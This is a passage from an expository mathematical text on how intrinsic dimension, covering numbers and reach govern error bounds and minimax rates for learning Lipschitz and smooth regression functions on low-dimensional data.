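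The Koch curve has infinite length and no tangent anywhere, but the constant in its covering bound is small. Extending the bound to the radii between these steps gives $N(\varepsilon) \le 1.7\,(1/\varepsilon)^{1.26}$ for all $\varepsilon \le 1/2$. A very rough set can therefore be easier to cover at practical radii than a smooth one with a smaller exponent. Nakada and Imaizumi use the Koch curve as their example of a low-dimensional set that isn't a manifold.

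### Manifolds

In a smooth $d$-dimensional manifold, every point has a neighbourhood that is a smoothly bent piece of $d$-dimensional space. Circles, spheres and the surface of a ring are examples. Let $\mathcal M$ be such a manifold, compact and without boundary, and let $V$ be its $d$-dimensional volume, which is length for a curve and area for a surface.

The packing argument for the unit ball also works for $\mathcal M$. If every ball of radius $\varepsilon/2$ centred on $\mathcal M$ contains a piece of $\mathcal M$ with volume at least $v$, then at most $V/v$ points of $\mathcal M$ can be pairwise more than $\varepsilon$ apart, so $N_{\text{in}}(\varepsilon, \mathcal M) \le V/v$. For a flat piece, $v$ is $\omega_d(\varepsilon/2)^d$, where $\omega_d$ is the volume of the $d$-dimensional unit ball. A manifold is nearly flat at small scales, so we expect $v$ to be about the same, but we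 need to know how small the scale must be.

The usual measure of this is the *reach* $\tau$, the largest distance such that every point closer than that to $\mathcal M$ has a unique nearest point on $\mathcal M$. A sphere's reach is its radius, since all its points are equally close to its centre. Where a curve bends with radius $r$, its reach is at most $r$. If two strands of a curve pass at distance $h$, a point midway between them can have a nearest point on each, so the reach is at most $h/2$. Niyogi, Smale and Weinberger (2004), in *Finding the Homology of Submanifolds with High Confidence from Random Samples*, use $1/\tau$ as a condition number because bounding it limits both curvature and near self-contact. They bound the manifold's volume in a small ball from below by projecting that piece onto the tangent plane at the ball's centre. Projection can't increase volume, and the image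 still contains a $d$-dimensional ball of almost the same radius.

*On Fast Johnson-Lindenstrauss Embeddings of Compact Submanifolds of $\mathbb{R}^N$ with Boundary* (2021) gives a precise statement, which holds over a wider range of radii:

$$N_{\text{in}}(\varepsilon, \mathcal M) \le \frac{V}{\omega_d\,(\varepsilon/2)^d}\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{24\tau^2}\right)^{-(d-1)} \quad \text{for } 0 < \varepsilon < 2\sqrt6\,\tau.$$

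The proof uses the fact that a manifold of reach $\tau$ has curvature at most that of a sphere of radius $\tau$. A theorem of Günther then shows that a small ball within the manifold has at least the volume of a ball of the same radius on that sphere. The correction for curvature is mild, increasing the bound by a factor of 1.7 when $d = 13$ and $\varepsilon = \tau$. If the manifold has an edge, the bound has another term, which grows only like $(1/\varepsilon)^{d-1}$.

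The restriction to small radii is necessary. Consider a closed tube of length 1 and radius 0.001, rounded off at both ends. Its area is only about 0.006, so at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the formula without the correction factor would allow fewer than one ball, but covering a length of 1 takes at least five. At that scale the tube is practically a curve, and its area does not determine its length. The theorem applies to this tube only for $\varepsilon$ below about 0.005.

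A similar lower bound holds, so the factor $V$ can't be an artefact of the proof. *Topological Inference for degree-Cech complexes* (2026) shows that the part of $\mathcal M$ inside a ball of radius $\varepsilon < \tau/2$ centred on $\mathcal M$ has volume at most $\omega_d\varepsilon^d(1 - 2\varepsilon/\tau)^{-d/2}$. Dividing $V$ by this gives a lower bound on the number of such balls needed to cover $\mathcal M$. For the unit circle at radius 0.1, the two bounds are 29 and 62, and the true number is 32. Most of the gap comes from halving the radius in the packing argument, which raises the upper bound by a factor of up to $2^d$. *Lower Bounds on the Low-Distortion Embedding Dimension of Submanifolds of $\mathbb{R}^n$* (2021) obtains a similar lower bound by comparison with hyperbolic space, where the volume of a ball grows faster with its radius than in flat space.

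### A tightly coiled curve

A wire coiled into a cylinder of radius 0.4 and height 1, with 50 turns spaced 0.02 apart, has a length of about 126. The wire bends gently, but its reach is only about 0.01 because neighbouring turns are close together.

At radius 0.001, each ball covers part of a single turn, and covering the wire takes about $126/0.002 = 63{,}000$ balls. Halving the radius doubles this number, as expected for a one-dimensional set. At radius 0.1, each ball covers parts of about ten turns, and about a hundred balls are enough. At this scale the coil is hard to distinguish from the surface of the cylinder, so halving the radius roughly quadruples the count.

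By the Lipschitz rule, a bound proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ still holds at every radius, but its constant has to be about half the wire's length. At radius 0.1 the bound is 629 balls, several times more than needed. If we wind the wire twice as tightly, its length doubles and its reach halves. The number of balls needed doubles at very small radii but hardly changes at radius 0.1. So the length determines the constant, and the reach determines how small the radius must be before the number of balls grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$.

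The reach also limits how large a manifold can fit into a given space. *Topological Inference for degree-Cech complexes* shows that the layer of points within distance $t < \tau$ of a closed surface of area $V$ in three dimensions has volume at least $2t(1 - t^2/(3\tau^2))V$. A surface in the unit cube with reach 0.01 can therefore have an area of at most about 80, since otherwise the layer would not fit into a slightly larger cube. This limit is much weaker in higher dimensions. The tube of radius $\tau$ around a closed curve in $D$ dimensions has volume $\omega_{D-1}\tau^{D-1}$ times the curve's length, so the length that fits can grow exponentially with $D$.

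### How the number of coordinates enters the constant

*Adversarial Manifold Estimation* (2020) notes that covering bounds of this kind depend on the manifold's dimension and volume and not on the ambient dimension $D$. The formula does not contain $D$, but the volume itself may depend on $D$.

For example, suppose every pixel of an image oscillates between 0 and 1 as a parameter $t$ goes from 0 to $2\pi$, with the pixels' starting points spread evenly over the cycle. The images form a circle of Euclidean radius $\sqrt{D/8}$. For $D = 784$ the radius is 9.9, and covering the circle takes 311 balls of radius 0.1. With balls of radius $\varepsilon$, the number needed grows like $\sqrt D/\varepsilon$, so the exponent of $1/\varepsilon$ is 1 for every $D$, but the constant grows like $\sqrt D$. The same growth appears in Nakada and Imaizumi's proof that manifolds have the expected Minkowski dimension.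 They write the manifold as a union of images of cubes $[0,1]^d$ under smooth maps. If each output coordinate has slope at most $L$, the maps stretch distances by a factor of up to $\sqrt D\,L$, and the constant in the covering bound contains $(\sqrt D\,L)^d$.

This growth depends partly on the choice of norm. In the maximum norm, at most 16 balls of radius 0.1 cover the circle of images, however many pixels there are. But a predictor that is Lipschitz in one norm may have a much larger Lipschitz constant in another, so choosing a norm that needs fewer balls doesn't necessarily make the learning problem easier.

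Changing the units does not help with the next curve. A Gray code is a list of all $2^D$ strings of $D$ zeros and ones, ordered so that consecutive strings differ in one digit, as do the last and first. Following the list gives a closed path along the edges of the unit cube that visits every corner. The path has Minkowski dimension 1, but covering it with balls of radius 0.4 in the maximum norm takes at least $2^D$ balls, because any two corners are at distance 1. This is exactly the number required to cover the entire cube. For $D = 784$ the constant is about $10^{236}$. Rounding the corners slightly would make the path smooth and barely change the constant. Kpotufe (2011), in *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension*, mentions such space-filling curves as data that are simple in every small region but complex as a whole.

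A manifold hypothesis by itself therefore doesn't guarantee a useful bound. The more helpful case is one in which a few parameters control the data and each has a limited effect. Fefferman, Gangopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising data using convex relaxations*, study one from cryo-electron microscopy, where the images show copies of a molecule in unknown orientations. An orientation in space has three degrees of freedom, and the authors prove that the map from orientation to clean image is Lipschitz. The clean images thus have dimension at most 3, even if different orientations give the same image and the set isn't a manifold. (Noise thickens the set, and its dimension may then be $D$.)

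### Other definitions of dimension

Several error bounds use a different notion of dimension, which matters because a set can be low-dimensional in one sense but not in another.

The *Hausdorff dimension* allows balls of different sizes in the same cover. Each ball of radius $r$ contributes $r^s$ to a sum, and the dimension is the infimum of the exponents $s$ for which some covers make this sum arbitrarily small. It is never larger than the Minkowski dimension, since covers by equal balls are a special case. The two differ on the set $\{0, 1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13, \dots\}$. We can give each point its own ball, with radii shrinking so fast that the sum is as small as we like for every $s > 0$, so the Hausdorff dimension is 0. With equal balls of radius $\varepsilon = 0.00005$, about a hundred points are so far from their neighbours that each needs its own ball, and the rest lie in an interval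 of length about 0.01, which takes another hundred balls to cover. In general, the count grows like $(1/\varepsilon)^{1/2}$, so the Minkowski dimension is 1/2. The averaging method uses cells of one size, so the Minkowski count applies to it.

The *Assouad dimension* compares every pair of scales, at every place in the set. It is the infimum of the exponents $d$ for which some constant $C$ satisfies

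$$N(r, A \cap B(x,R)) \le C\left(\frac Rr\right)^d \quad \text{for all } x \in A \text{ and } 0 < r < R,$$

where $B(x,R)$ is the ball of radius $R$ around $x$. If we fix $R$ at the diameter of the set, we get the Minkowski bound back, so the Assouad dimension is at least as large. For the set of reciprocals it is 1, because near zero the points are so dense that, at suitable pairs of scales, they are as hard to cover as an interval. Computer scientists often use the closely related *doubling dimension*, the smallest $k$ such that $2^k$ balls of half the radius always cover the part of the set inside a ball. Repeated halving shows that the Assouad dimension is at most $k$.

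These three dimensions describe sets and ignore how often inputs occur in each part. But the packing argument also works with probability in place of volume. If every ball of radius $r \le 1$ around a point of the support has probability at least $c\,r^d$, then at most $1/(c\,(\varepsilon/2)^d)$ such balls of radius $\varepsilon/2$ can be disjoint, and this bounds the covering number. For the uniform distribution on a manifold of volume $V$, *VC-Dimension and Generalization in Geometric Machine Learning with Applications to Active Learning* (Do, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) gives $c = \omega_d/(2V)$ at sufficiently small radii. An upper bound on curvature affects only how small the radii must be. Fefferman and colleagues want a condition that also holds at large radii, and their constant is smaller, of order $\tau^d/V$ up to a factor exponential in $d$.

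A probability distribution $\mu$ is a *doubling measure* if there is a constant $C_{db}$ such that

$$\mu(B(x,r)) \le C_{db}\,\mu(B(x,r/2))$$

for every $x$ in the support and every $r > 0$. Shrinking a ball by a factor $t < 1$ then reduces its probability by at most a factor $C\,t^{-d}$ for some $C$ and $d$, and the infimum of the possible exponents $d$ is the *regularity dimension* of $\mu$. It bounds the Assouad dimension of the support from above. To see this, take points in $B(x,R)$ that are pairwise more than $r$ apart. The balls of radius $r/2$ around them don't overlap and lie in $B(x,2R)$, while the ball of radius $3R$ around any of them contains $B(x,2R)$. Each small ball therefore has at least a fraction $(r/6R)^d/C$ of the probability of $B(x,2R)$, so there are at most $C(6R/r)^d$ points. Altogether,

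$$\text{Hausdorff} \le \text{Minkowski} \le \text{Assouad} \le \text{regularity}.$$

Nakada and Imaizumi cite the resulting inequality between the Minkowski and regularity dimensions as a reason to prefer the Minkowski dimension, since a theorem that assumes only that this dimension is small covers more distributions.

| Support and distribution | Hausdorff | Minkowski | Assouad | Regularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
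| Circle, uniform | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Koch curve, equal weight on equal pieces | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| $\{0, 1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13, \dots\}$, any doubling measure | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | at least 1 |
| Interval $[0,1]$, density $5x^4$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Square with a segment attached, half the probability on each | 2 | 2 | 2 | none |

With the density $5x^4$, an input falls within $r$ of zero with probability $r^5$, so inputs near zero are as sparse as they would be near a point in five-dimensional space. The set is still an interval, so its covering numbers are the same as before.

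The measure in the last row isn't doubling. Suppose a point of the square lies at a small distance $\delta$ from where the segment begins. The ball of radius $2\delta$ around it contains a piece of the segment and has probability of order $\delta$. The ball of radius $\delta/2$ contains only part of the square and has probability of order $\delta^2$. Halving the radius twice therefore reduces the probability by a factor of order $1/\delta$, which grows without bound as $\delta$ shrinks.

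On a compact manifold, this problem doesn't arise if the density lies between two positive constants. *Non-Asymptotic Rates for Manifold, Tangent Space, and Curvature Estimation* (2017) shows that, under this condition, a ball of radius $r$ has probability of order $r^d$ for $r$ up to a quarter of the reach. The measure is therefore doubling with exponent $d$ at small scales.

At larger scales the choice of exponent is less clear. Kpotufe notes that $\log_2 C_{db}$ always works as an exponent, with $C = C_{db}$. For the uniform distribution on the coiled wire, this exponent is above 2, because doubling the radius of a ball can include more turns and multiply its probability by more than four. The wire's regularity dimension is 1, but exponents near 1 require $C$ to be above 60. With few examples, the larger exponent and smaller constant may well give the better bound. Kpotufe avoids choosing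 one pair for the whole space by requiring the inequality only for balls inside a given neighbourhood of the point where the learner makes a prediction. In a neighbourhood smaller than the gap between turns, the wire is one-dimensional with a small constant, however long it is.

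## From a cover to an error bound for a class of predictors

So far, covering numbers and dimensions have described where the inputs lie, but a learner chooses a function. Suppose it picks the predictor with the smallest training error from a fixed class $\mathcal F$. That error tends to be lower than the predictor's error on new data, because the learner picked the predictor for its fit to these particular examples. The gap can be larger for a larger class, and a covering number of the class bounds it.

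### Finitely many predictors

Let outputs and predictions lie between 0 and 1, so that the squared error on a single example does too. If we fix a predictor $f$ before seeing the data, its training error is an average of $n$ independent numbers whose mean is the test error. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that such an average is far from its mean:

$$P\big(|\text{training error}(f) - \text{test error}(f)| > t\big) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

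With $K$ predictors in the class, the chance that at least one of them has a gap above $t$ is at most the sum of the $K$ separate chances, $2Ke^{-2nt^2}$. This step is the *union bound*. Setting the sum equal to $\delta$ and solving for $t$, we find that with probability at least $1 - \delta$ every predictor in the class has a gap of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2K/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Because the bound holds for all $K$ predictors at once, it holds for whichever one the learner picks. If the learner picks the one with the lowest training error, its test error exceeds the lowest in the class by at most twice the gap. For $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the gap is 0.016 for one predictor and 0.031 for a million.

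The union bound gives nothing for an infinite class, so we apply it to a net. Let $N(\eta, \mathcal F)$ be the covering number of the class when the distance between two predictors is their largest difference on the support. Changing a prediction by $\eta$ changes its squared error by at most $2\eta$. Moving from a predictor to the nearest centre therefore changes the training and test errors by at most $2\eta$ each, and every predictor in $\mathcal F$ has a gap of at most

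$$4\eta + \sqrt{\frac{\log(2N_{\text{in}}(\eta, \mathcal F)/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

*Towards Empirical Process Theory for Vector-Valued Functions* (2022) gives the same conversion, from a cover of predictors to a cover of their losses, for any loss that is Lipschitz in the prediction, not just squared error.

### Predictors with finitely many parameters

Suppose that $p$ parameters determine each predictor, that the parameter vectors fill the Euclidean unit ball, and that the loss on every example is Lipschitz in the parameters with constant 1. The volume argument gives a net of the ball with at most $(1 + 2/\varepsilon)^p$ points, where $\varepsilon$ is a distance between parameter vectors. The gap is then at most

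$$2\varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{p\log(1 + 2/\varepsilon) + \log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For $p = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $n = 100{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the net may have as many as $10^{230}$ points, but the square-root term is only about 0.05. The first term adds 0.02. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.001 makes the first term negligible and raises the square-root term to 0.06.

The Lipschitz constant matters about as little. If it is a million instead of 1, we need a parameter net a million times finer, but the square root only goes from 0.05 to 0.10. This makes the method usable for neural networks, whose Lipschitz constants in the parameters can be very large.

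A class can be smaller than its number of parameters suggests, since different parameters may give the same function. For models that are polynomial in inputs and parameters, *Algebra Unveils Deep Learning* (Marchetti, Shahverdi and colleagues, 2025) bounds the metric entropy of the set of functions by a multiple of $m\log(g/\varepsilon)$ plus a constant, where $m$ is the dimension of that set and $g$ is its degree, an algebraic measure of how curved it is. For example, a network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units, one output and no nonlinearity or offsets has 78,500 parameters, but it computes only linear functions of the input, so $m = 784$.

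This calculation does not require the inputs to lie on a low-dimensional set. The ambient dimension matters only if it affects $p$ or the Lipschitz constant. For example, a linear predictor with one weight per pixel has $p = D$, which is manageable.

### A net over inputs that costs only a logarithm

A union bound can also run over inputs. Kernel methods rely on a function $k(x, z)$, the *kernel*, which measures how similar two inputs are. Rahimi and Recht (2007), in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, speed them up by replacing the kernel with an average of random waves. For suitable kernels that depend only on the difference $x - z$, there is a distribution of frequency vectors $w$ for which $k(x,z)$ is the mean of $\cos(w \cdot (x - z))$. We can draw $J$ frequencies and use the average

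$$s(x,z) = \frac1J\sum_{j=1}^J \cos\big(w_j\cdot(x - z)\big).$$

At one fixed pair of inputs, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of an error above $t$ by $2e^{-Jt^2/2}$, but the method needs a small error at all pairs simultaneously. Szabó (2015), in *Random Kitchen Sinks*, lays out a proof that covers the differences $x - z$, applies a union bound to the centres, and uses the smoothness of $s - k$ to extend the result to the remaining differences. He also points out that a cover of the differences is not enough for a popular variant of the features, which adds a random phase to each wave and so makes the approximation depend on $x + z$ as well.

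If $s - k$ has Lipschitz constant at most $\Lambda$, and $N_\Delta$ balls of radius $t/(2\Lambda)$ cover the differences, it suffices to take

$$J \ge \frac{8}{t^2}\log\frac{2N_\Delta}{\delta}.$$

The logarithm grows in proportion to $D$ when the inputs fill a cube, but only in proportion to $2d$ when they lie in a set of dimension $d$, because pairs of inputs, and therefore their differences, then have dimension at most $2d$. (The constant $\Lambda$ depends on the random frequencies and typically grows with $D$, but it is inside the logarithm.) *Ridge Kernel Averaging and Uniform Approximation* (2025) proves a uniform bound for a wider family of random features, also in terms of the covering number of the input set. A low intrinsic dimension reduces the number of waves needed, but that number would have been manageable even with 784 dimensions. The bound doesn't yet cover how many examples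 the learner needs.

### All Lipschitz functions on a set

Let $\mathcal F$ be the class of all functions from the support $A$ to $[0,1]$ with Lipschitz constant at most $L$. No finite list of parameters describes this class exactly, but a function's values at the centres of a fine cover determine it up to a small error. We can therefore count functions, up to that error, by counting lists of rounded values.

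More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, give a version of this argument for connected sets. Adapted to functions with values in $[0,1]$, it goes as follows:

1. Choose an ε-net of $A$ with centres in $A$ and $\varepsilon = \eta/(8L)$. Let $m$ be the number of centres.
2. Round the value of each function at each centre to the nearest multiple of $\eta/4$, which moves it by at most $\eta/8$.
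3. If two functions have the same rounded values, they differ by at most $\eta/4$ at the centres. Any other input is within $\varepsilon$ of a centre, and over that distance each function changes by at most $L\varepsilon = \eta/8$, so the two differ by at most $\eta/2$ everywhere. One function for each possible list of rounded values therefore gives an η-net.
4. Count the lists. The first centre has at most $2 + 4/\eta$ possible values. Because $A$ is connected, we can reach every other centre by steps between centres at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. Over one step the function changes by at most $\eta/4$ and its rounded value by at most $\eta/2$, which leaves five possibilities.

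There are thus at most $(2 + 4/\eta)\,5^{m-1}$ lists. (If $A$ is not connected, each separate piece needs its own starting value, which costs at most an extra factor of order $\log(1/\eta)$ in the entropy.)

For a lower bound, take $M(2\eta/L, A)$ points of $A$ that are pairwise more than $2\eta/L$ apart. Start from the constant function 1/2 and put either a small cone-shaped bump or an equally deep dent at every point, with slope $L$ and supports that don't overlap. Every combination of bumps and dents is a Lipschitz function with constant $L$. Two different combinations differ by more than $2\eta$ at some point, so no ball of radius $\eta$ contains both. Altogether, for $\eta < 1/2$,

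$$\log 2\cdot M\!\left(\frac{2\eta}{L}, A\right) \le \log N(\eta, \mathcal F) \le \log 5\cdot N_{\text{in}}\!\left(\frac{\eta}{8L}, A\right) + \log\!\left(2 + \frac4\eta\right).$$

The *logarithm* of the number of functions is on the order of the *number* of balls that cover the inputs. For the unit circle with $L = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the entropy lies between about 21 and 410. These bounds are far apart, but both double when we halve $\eta$.

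Intrinsic dimension enters at this step. If $N(\varepsilon, A) \le C(1/\varepsilon)^d$, the metric entropy of the class grows no faster than $(1/\eta)^d$, regardless of the number of coordinates. More and colleagues bound the number of centres by comparing volumes in the surrounding space, so the exponent in their theorem is the ambient dimension, but the construction uses only the centres. *Efficient Regression in Metric Spaces via Approximate Lipschitz Extension* (2011) states the estimate for any metric space and calls it a bound on "covering numbers by covering numbers".

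The error bound for Lipschitz functions contains the covering number of the inputs itself, whereas the bound for $p$ parameters contained only the logarithm of the covering number of the parameter region. The Lipschitz bound is therefore useful only if there are more examples than balls in the cover. Covering a full 784-dimensional region at any useful radius would take far more balls than any realistic number of examples, so the assumption of a thin support matters much more here than it did for the random waves.

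A recent bound for trained networks also involves a covering number without a logarithm. Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, avoid a union over a class, partly because such uniform bounds can be vacuous for deep networks. They study how much a fitted network's predictions change when one noisy output changes. This depends on an effective number of parameters, which they bound by a curvature factor times

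$$\mathcal C_J(\varepsilon) + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty on large weights and $\mathcal C_J(\varepsilon)$ is the covering number of the network's gradients with respect to its weights, one gradient per training input. If the inputs lie on a $d$-dimensional manifold and the gradients vary smoothly along it, the covering number grows like $\varepsilon^{-d}$ and the best radius gives $\lambda^{-d/(d+2)}$. It is the same balance as for averages over cells, with gradients in place of inputs.

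### The slow rate

To find a rate for the Lipschitz class, set $L$ and the other constants to 1, so that $\log N(\eta, \mathcal F) = \eta^{-d}$. The bound from a single net is then of order

$$\eta + \sqrt{\frac{\eta^{-d}}{n}},$$

and the best choice of $\eta$ gives $n^{-1/(d+2)}$. This is wasteful. The union bound treats the centres as unrelated functions, although neighbouring centres have almost the same errors.

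A better argument uses the *Rademacher complexity* of the class,

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(\mathcal F) = \mathbb E_s \sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s_i f(X_i),$$

where the signs $s_i$ are $+1$ or $-1$ by independent fair coin tosses. It measures how well the class can match pure noise at the observed inputs. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the test error of every predictor exceeds its training error by at most twice the expected Rademacher complexity of the losses, plus $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2n)}$. For squared error with values in $[0,1]$, the complexity of the losses is at most twice that of the predictors.

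For $K$ functions with values between $-b$ and $b$, the Rademacher complexity is at most $b\sqrt{2\log K/n}$, a result known as Massart's lemma. The factor $b$ is important because it makes small functions cheap. *Chaining* takes advantage of this by using a whole sequence of nets, with radii $\eta_k = 2^{-k}$. Let $f_k$ be the centre closest to $f$ in the $k$-th net, and write

$$f = f_0 + (f_1 - f_0) + (f_2 - f_1) + \dots$$

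The difference $f_k - f_{k-1}$ is at most $\eta_k + \eta_{k-1} = 3\eta_k$ in size, and there are at most $N(\eta_k, \mathcal F)^2$ such differences. By Massart's lemma, the $k$-th step costs at most $6\eta_k\sqrt{\log N(\eta_k, \mathcal F)/n}$. Since $6\eta_k = 12(\eta_k - \eta_{k+1})$, the sum over all steps is at most an integral. We can also stop at any radius $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and accept the remaining error. The result is Dudley's bound, here in the form used by Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tsybakov (2013), in *Empirical entropy, minimax regret and minimax risk*:

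$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(\mathcal F) \le \frac{12}{\sqrt n}\int_\alpha^1\sqrt{\log N(\eta,\mathcal F)}\,d\eta + 4\alpha.$$

With $\log N = \eta^{-d}$, the integrand is $\eta^{-d/2}$. For $d < 2$ the integral is finite even at $\alpha = 0$, and the bound is of order $n^{-1/2}$. For $d = 2$ there is an extra factor of $\log n$. For $d > 2$ the integral is at most $\frac{2}{d-2}\alpha^{-(d-2)/2}$, and $\alpha = n^{-1/d}$ gives

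$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(\mathcal F) \le \left(4 + \frac{24}{d-2}\right)n^{-1/d}.$$

*Adaptive Metric Dimensionality Reduction* (2013) derives a bound in the same way for Lipschitz classes on general metric spaces, starting from the doubling dimension. The constants are not negligible. For $d = 13$ the factor in brackets is 6.2, and the bound is uninformative until it falls below 1, at about $2 \times 10^{10}$ examples.

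The exponent $1/d$ is right for this quantity. If $n$ inputs spread evenly over a $d$-dimensional set, neighbours are about $n^{-1/d}$ apart. A Lipschitz function can then have a separate bump or dent of about that size at each input, arranged to match any pattern of random signs. Some function in the class therefore has a gap of this order between its training and test errors. But the learner might not choose that function, so a faster rate is possible.

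### The fast rate for squared error

For the error relative to the target, $\mathbb E(\hat f(X) - f_0(X))^2$, we can use the fact that predictors close to the target are easy to compare with it. Write

$$g_f = (f(X) - Y)^2 - (f_0(X) - Y)^2$$

for the excess loss of $f$ on a random example. By the earlier split of the test error, its mean is $\|f - f_0\|^2$, the mean squared distance between $f$ and the target. Factoring the difference of squares gives $|g_f| \le 2|f(X) - f_0(X)|$, so

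$$\mathbb E\,g_f^2 \le 4\,\|f - f_0\|^2 = 4\,\mathbb E\,g_f.$$

A predictor with a small excess error thus has an excess loss with small variance. Hoeffding's inequality ignores the variance, but Bernstein's inequality uses it. Over a net of $N$ predictors, the average excess loss on the sample differs from its mean $r$ by at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{r\log(N/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{\log(N/\delta)}{n}.$$

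If a predictor fits the sample at least as well as the target does, its average excess loss is at most zero, so $r$ can't be larger than this deviation. Therefore $r$ is at most of order $\log(N/\delta)/n$, without a square root. Restricting the analysis to predictors near the target in this way is called *localisation*. Jiao and colleagues prove a general version for bounded losses whose variance is at most a multiple of their mean.

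The target itself need not be in the net, but if it belongs to $\mathcal F$, some centre is within $\eta$ of it and has a mean excess loss of at most $\eta^2$. With probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, the centre with the smallest training error therefore satisfies

$$\|\hat f - f_0\|^2 \le 4\eta^2 + C\,\frac{\log(N_{\text{in}}(\eta,\mathcal F)/\delta)}{n}.$$

With $\log N = \eta^{-d}$, the two terms balance when $\eta^{-d} = n\eta^2$, which gives the rate $n^{-2/(2+d)}$. This is Stone's rate for Lipschitz targets with $d$ in place of $D$, as we hoped when we counted occupied cells.

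| Argument | Rate | Sample growth needed to halve the bound, $d = 13$ |
|---|---|---|
| One net, Hoeffding | $n^{-1/(d+2)}$ | 32,768 |
| Chaining | $n^{-1/d}$ | 8,192 |
| Localisation, target in the class | $n^{-2/(2+d)}$ | about 180 |

Rakhlin and colleagues build a net of functions without knowing $A$ by splitting the sample. They build the net from one part, measuring distances between functions only at the inputs in that part, and use the rest to choose and combine predictors. They still need to know the exponent $d$ to set the net's radius.

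The learner also has to use the net, or something like it, because for $d > 2$ minimising the training error over the whole class can converge more slowly than the best possible rate, as *On the Minimal Error of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2021) discusses. *On the Variance, Admissibility, and Stability of Empirical Risk Minimization* (Kur, Putterman and Rakhlin, 2023) shows that for convex classes, such as the Lipschitz functions, the variance of the fitted function shrinks at the best possible rate under mild assumptions. Any shortfall therefore comes from bias, a systematic difference between the target and the average fitted function. Nobody has a complete criterion for which large classes have this slower rate.

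A stronger restriction is that the target must belong to the Lipschitz class $\mathcal F$, or nearly so, because low-dimensional support alone doesn't guarantee the $n^{-2/(2+d)}$ rate. The rate still holds if the squared distance from the target to the class is at most $n^{-2/(2+d)}$. For a general target, the learner can only try to match the best predictor in $\mathcal F$. Rakhlin and colleagues show that for $d = 13$ the best guarantee on the excess error over that predictor lies between $n^{-1/12}$ and $n^{-1/13}$, up to logarithmic factors.

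### Smoother targets

For a target with smoothness $\beta$ on the surrounding cube, we can record more than its value at each centre. Write $\beta = k + \gamma$ as before. A Taylor polynomial of degree $k$ around a centre approximates the function within distance $\varepsilon$ up to an error of order $\varepsilon^\beta$, so a cover of radius $\varepsilon = \eta^{1/\beta}$ is fine enough. Rounding the coefficients of these polynomials gives

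$$\log N(\eta, \mathcal F) \le C'\,\eta^{-d/\beta}.$$

On the full cube, where $d = D$, this is the classical result of Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov. The entropy exponent is now $d/\beta$ instead of $d$, and the same calculations give the slow rate $n^{-\beta/d}$ (for $d > 2\beta$) and the fast rate

$$n^{-2\beta/(2\beta + d)}.$$

The constant $C'$ includes the number of coefficients in each polynomial, which grows as rapidly with $D$ as it did for local polynomial fits. This construction therefore removes the ambient dimension from the exponent but not from the prefactor.

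### Why no method does better

The bumps and dents that bounded the entropy from below also limit how accurate any learning method can be. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, and every ball of small radius $r$ around a point of $A$ has probability between $c\,r^d$ and $C\,r^d$. Choose a largest set of $m$ points in $A$ that are pairwise more than $r$ apart. Balls of radius $r$ around them cover $A$, and each has probability at most $C\,r^d$, so $m$ is at least $1/(C\,r^d)$.

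Put a bump or a dent of height $Lr/2$ at each point. A standard lemma of coding theory, due to Varshamov and Gilbert, selects at least $2^{m/8}$ of the $2^m$ combinations such that any two differ at no fewer than $m/8$ of the points. These are the candidate targets. Two of them differ by at least $Lr/2$ on the inner half of every bump where they disagree, and each such region has probability of order $r^d$. Their mean squared distance is therefore of order at least

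$$\frac m8\cdot\left(\frac{Lr}{2}\right)^2\cdot r^d,$$

which is of order $r^2$, since $m r^d$ is bounded below. A learner whose squared error is much smaller than $r^2$ could identify the true candidate by taking the one closest to its prediction.

Fano's inequality limits how often anyone can do this. If the truth is one of $K$ equally likely candidates and the data carry an amount $I$ of information about which one, measured with natural logarithms, any guess is wrong with probability at least

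$$1 - \frac{I + \log 2}{\log K}.$$

With Gaussian noise, the information that $n$ examples provide about which candidate is correct is at most $n/(2\sigma^2)$ times the largest mean squared distance between two candidates. That distance is at most $L^2r^2$, so the information is at most $nL^2r^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Identifying the correct candidate requires information comparable to the logarithm of the number of candidates, which is of order $r^{-d}$. If $r$ is a small enough multiple of $n^{-1/(2+d)}$, the examples provide only a fraction of this, and every method has a squared error of order at least $r^2$, or $n^{-2/(2+d)}$, for some candidate.

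For smoothness $\beta$, the bumps must have height of order $r^\beta$, and the same balance gives the rate $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$. Jiao and colleagues carry out this argument on the full cube, for input densities bounded between two positive constants.

### The mass of small balls

The upper bounds used only a cover of the support, but the lower bound also used the probability of small balls. A lower bound for a fixed input distribution needs some such condition. For example, suppose the points of the cube with rational coordinates are listed in some order and the $k$-th point occurs with probability $2^{-k}$. These points are dense, so the support is the whole cube and has Minkowski dimension $D$. The cube has room for many bumps, but inputs almost never occur where nearly all of them would be. A learner can therefore do well by averaging the outputs it has seen at each point. Only about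 $\log_2 n$ points have probability above $1/n$. Each adds about $\sigma^2/n$ to the error, and the rest together have probability of order $1/n$, so the error falls roughly like $(\log n)/n$ in any number of dimensions.

The minimax rate can still be read off from an entropy if the distance between functions takes the distribution into account. Kur and colleagues recall that, with Gaussian noise and under mild assumptions, the minimax squared error is of order $\eta^2$, where $\eta$ solves

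$$\log N(\eta, \mathcal F) = n\eta^2$$

and the distance is now the root-mean-square difference over random inputs. In that distance, bumps at improbable points are tiny, and the class in the example has very low entropy.
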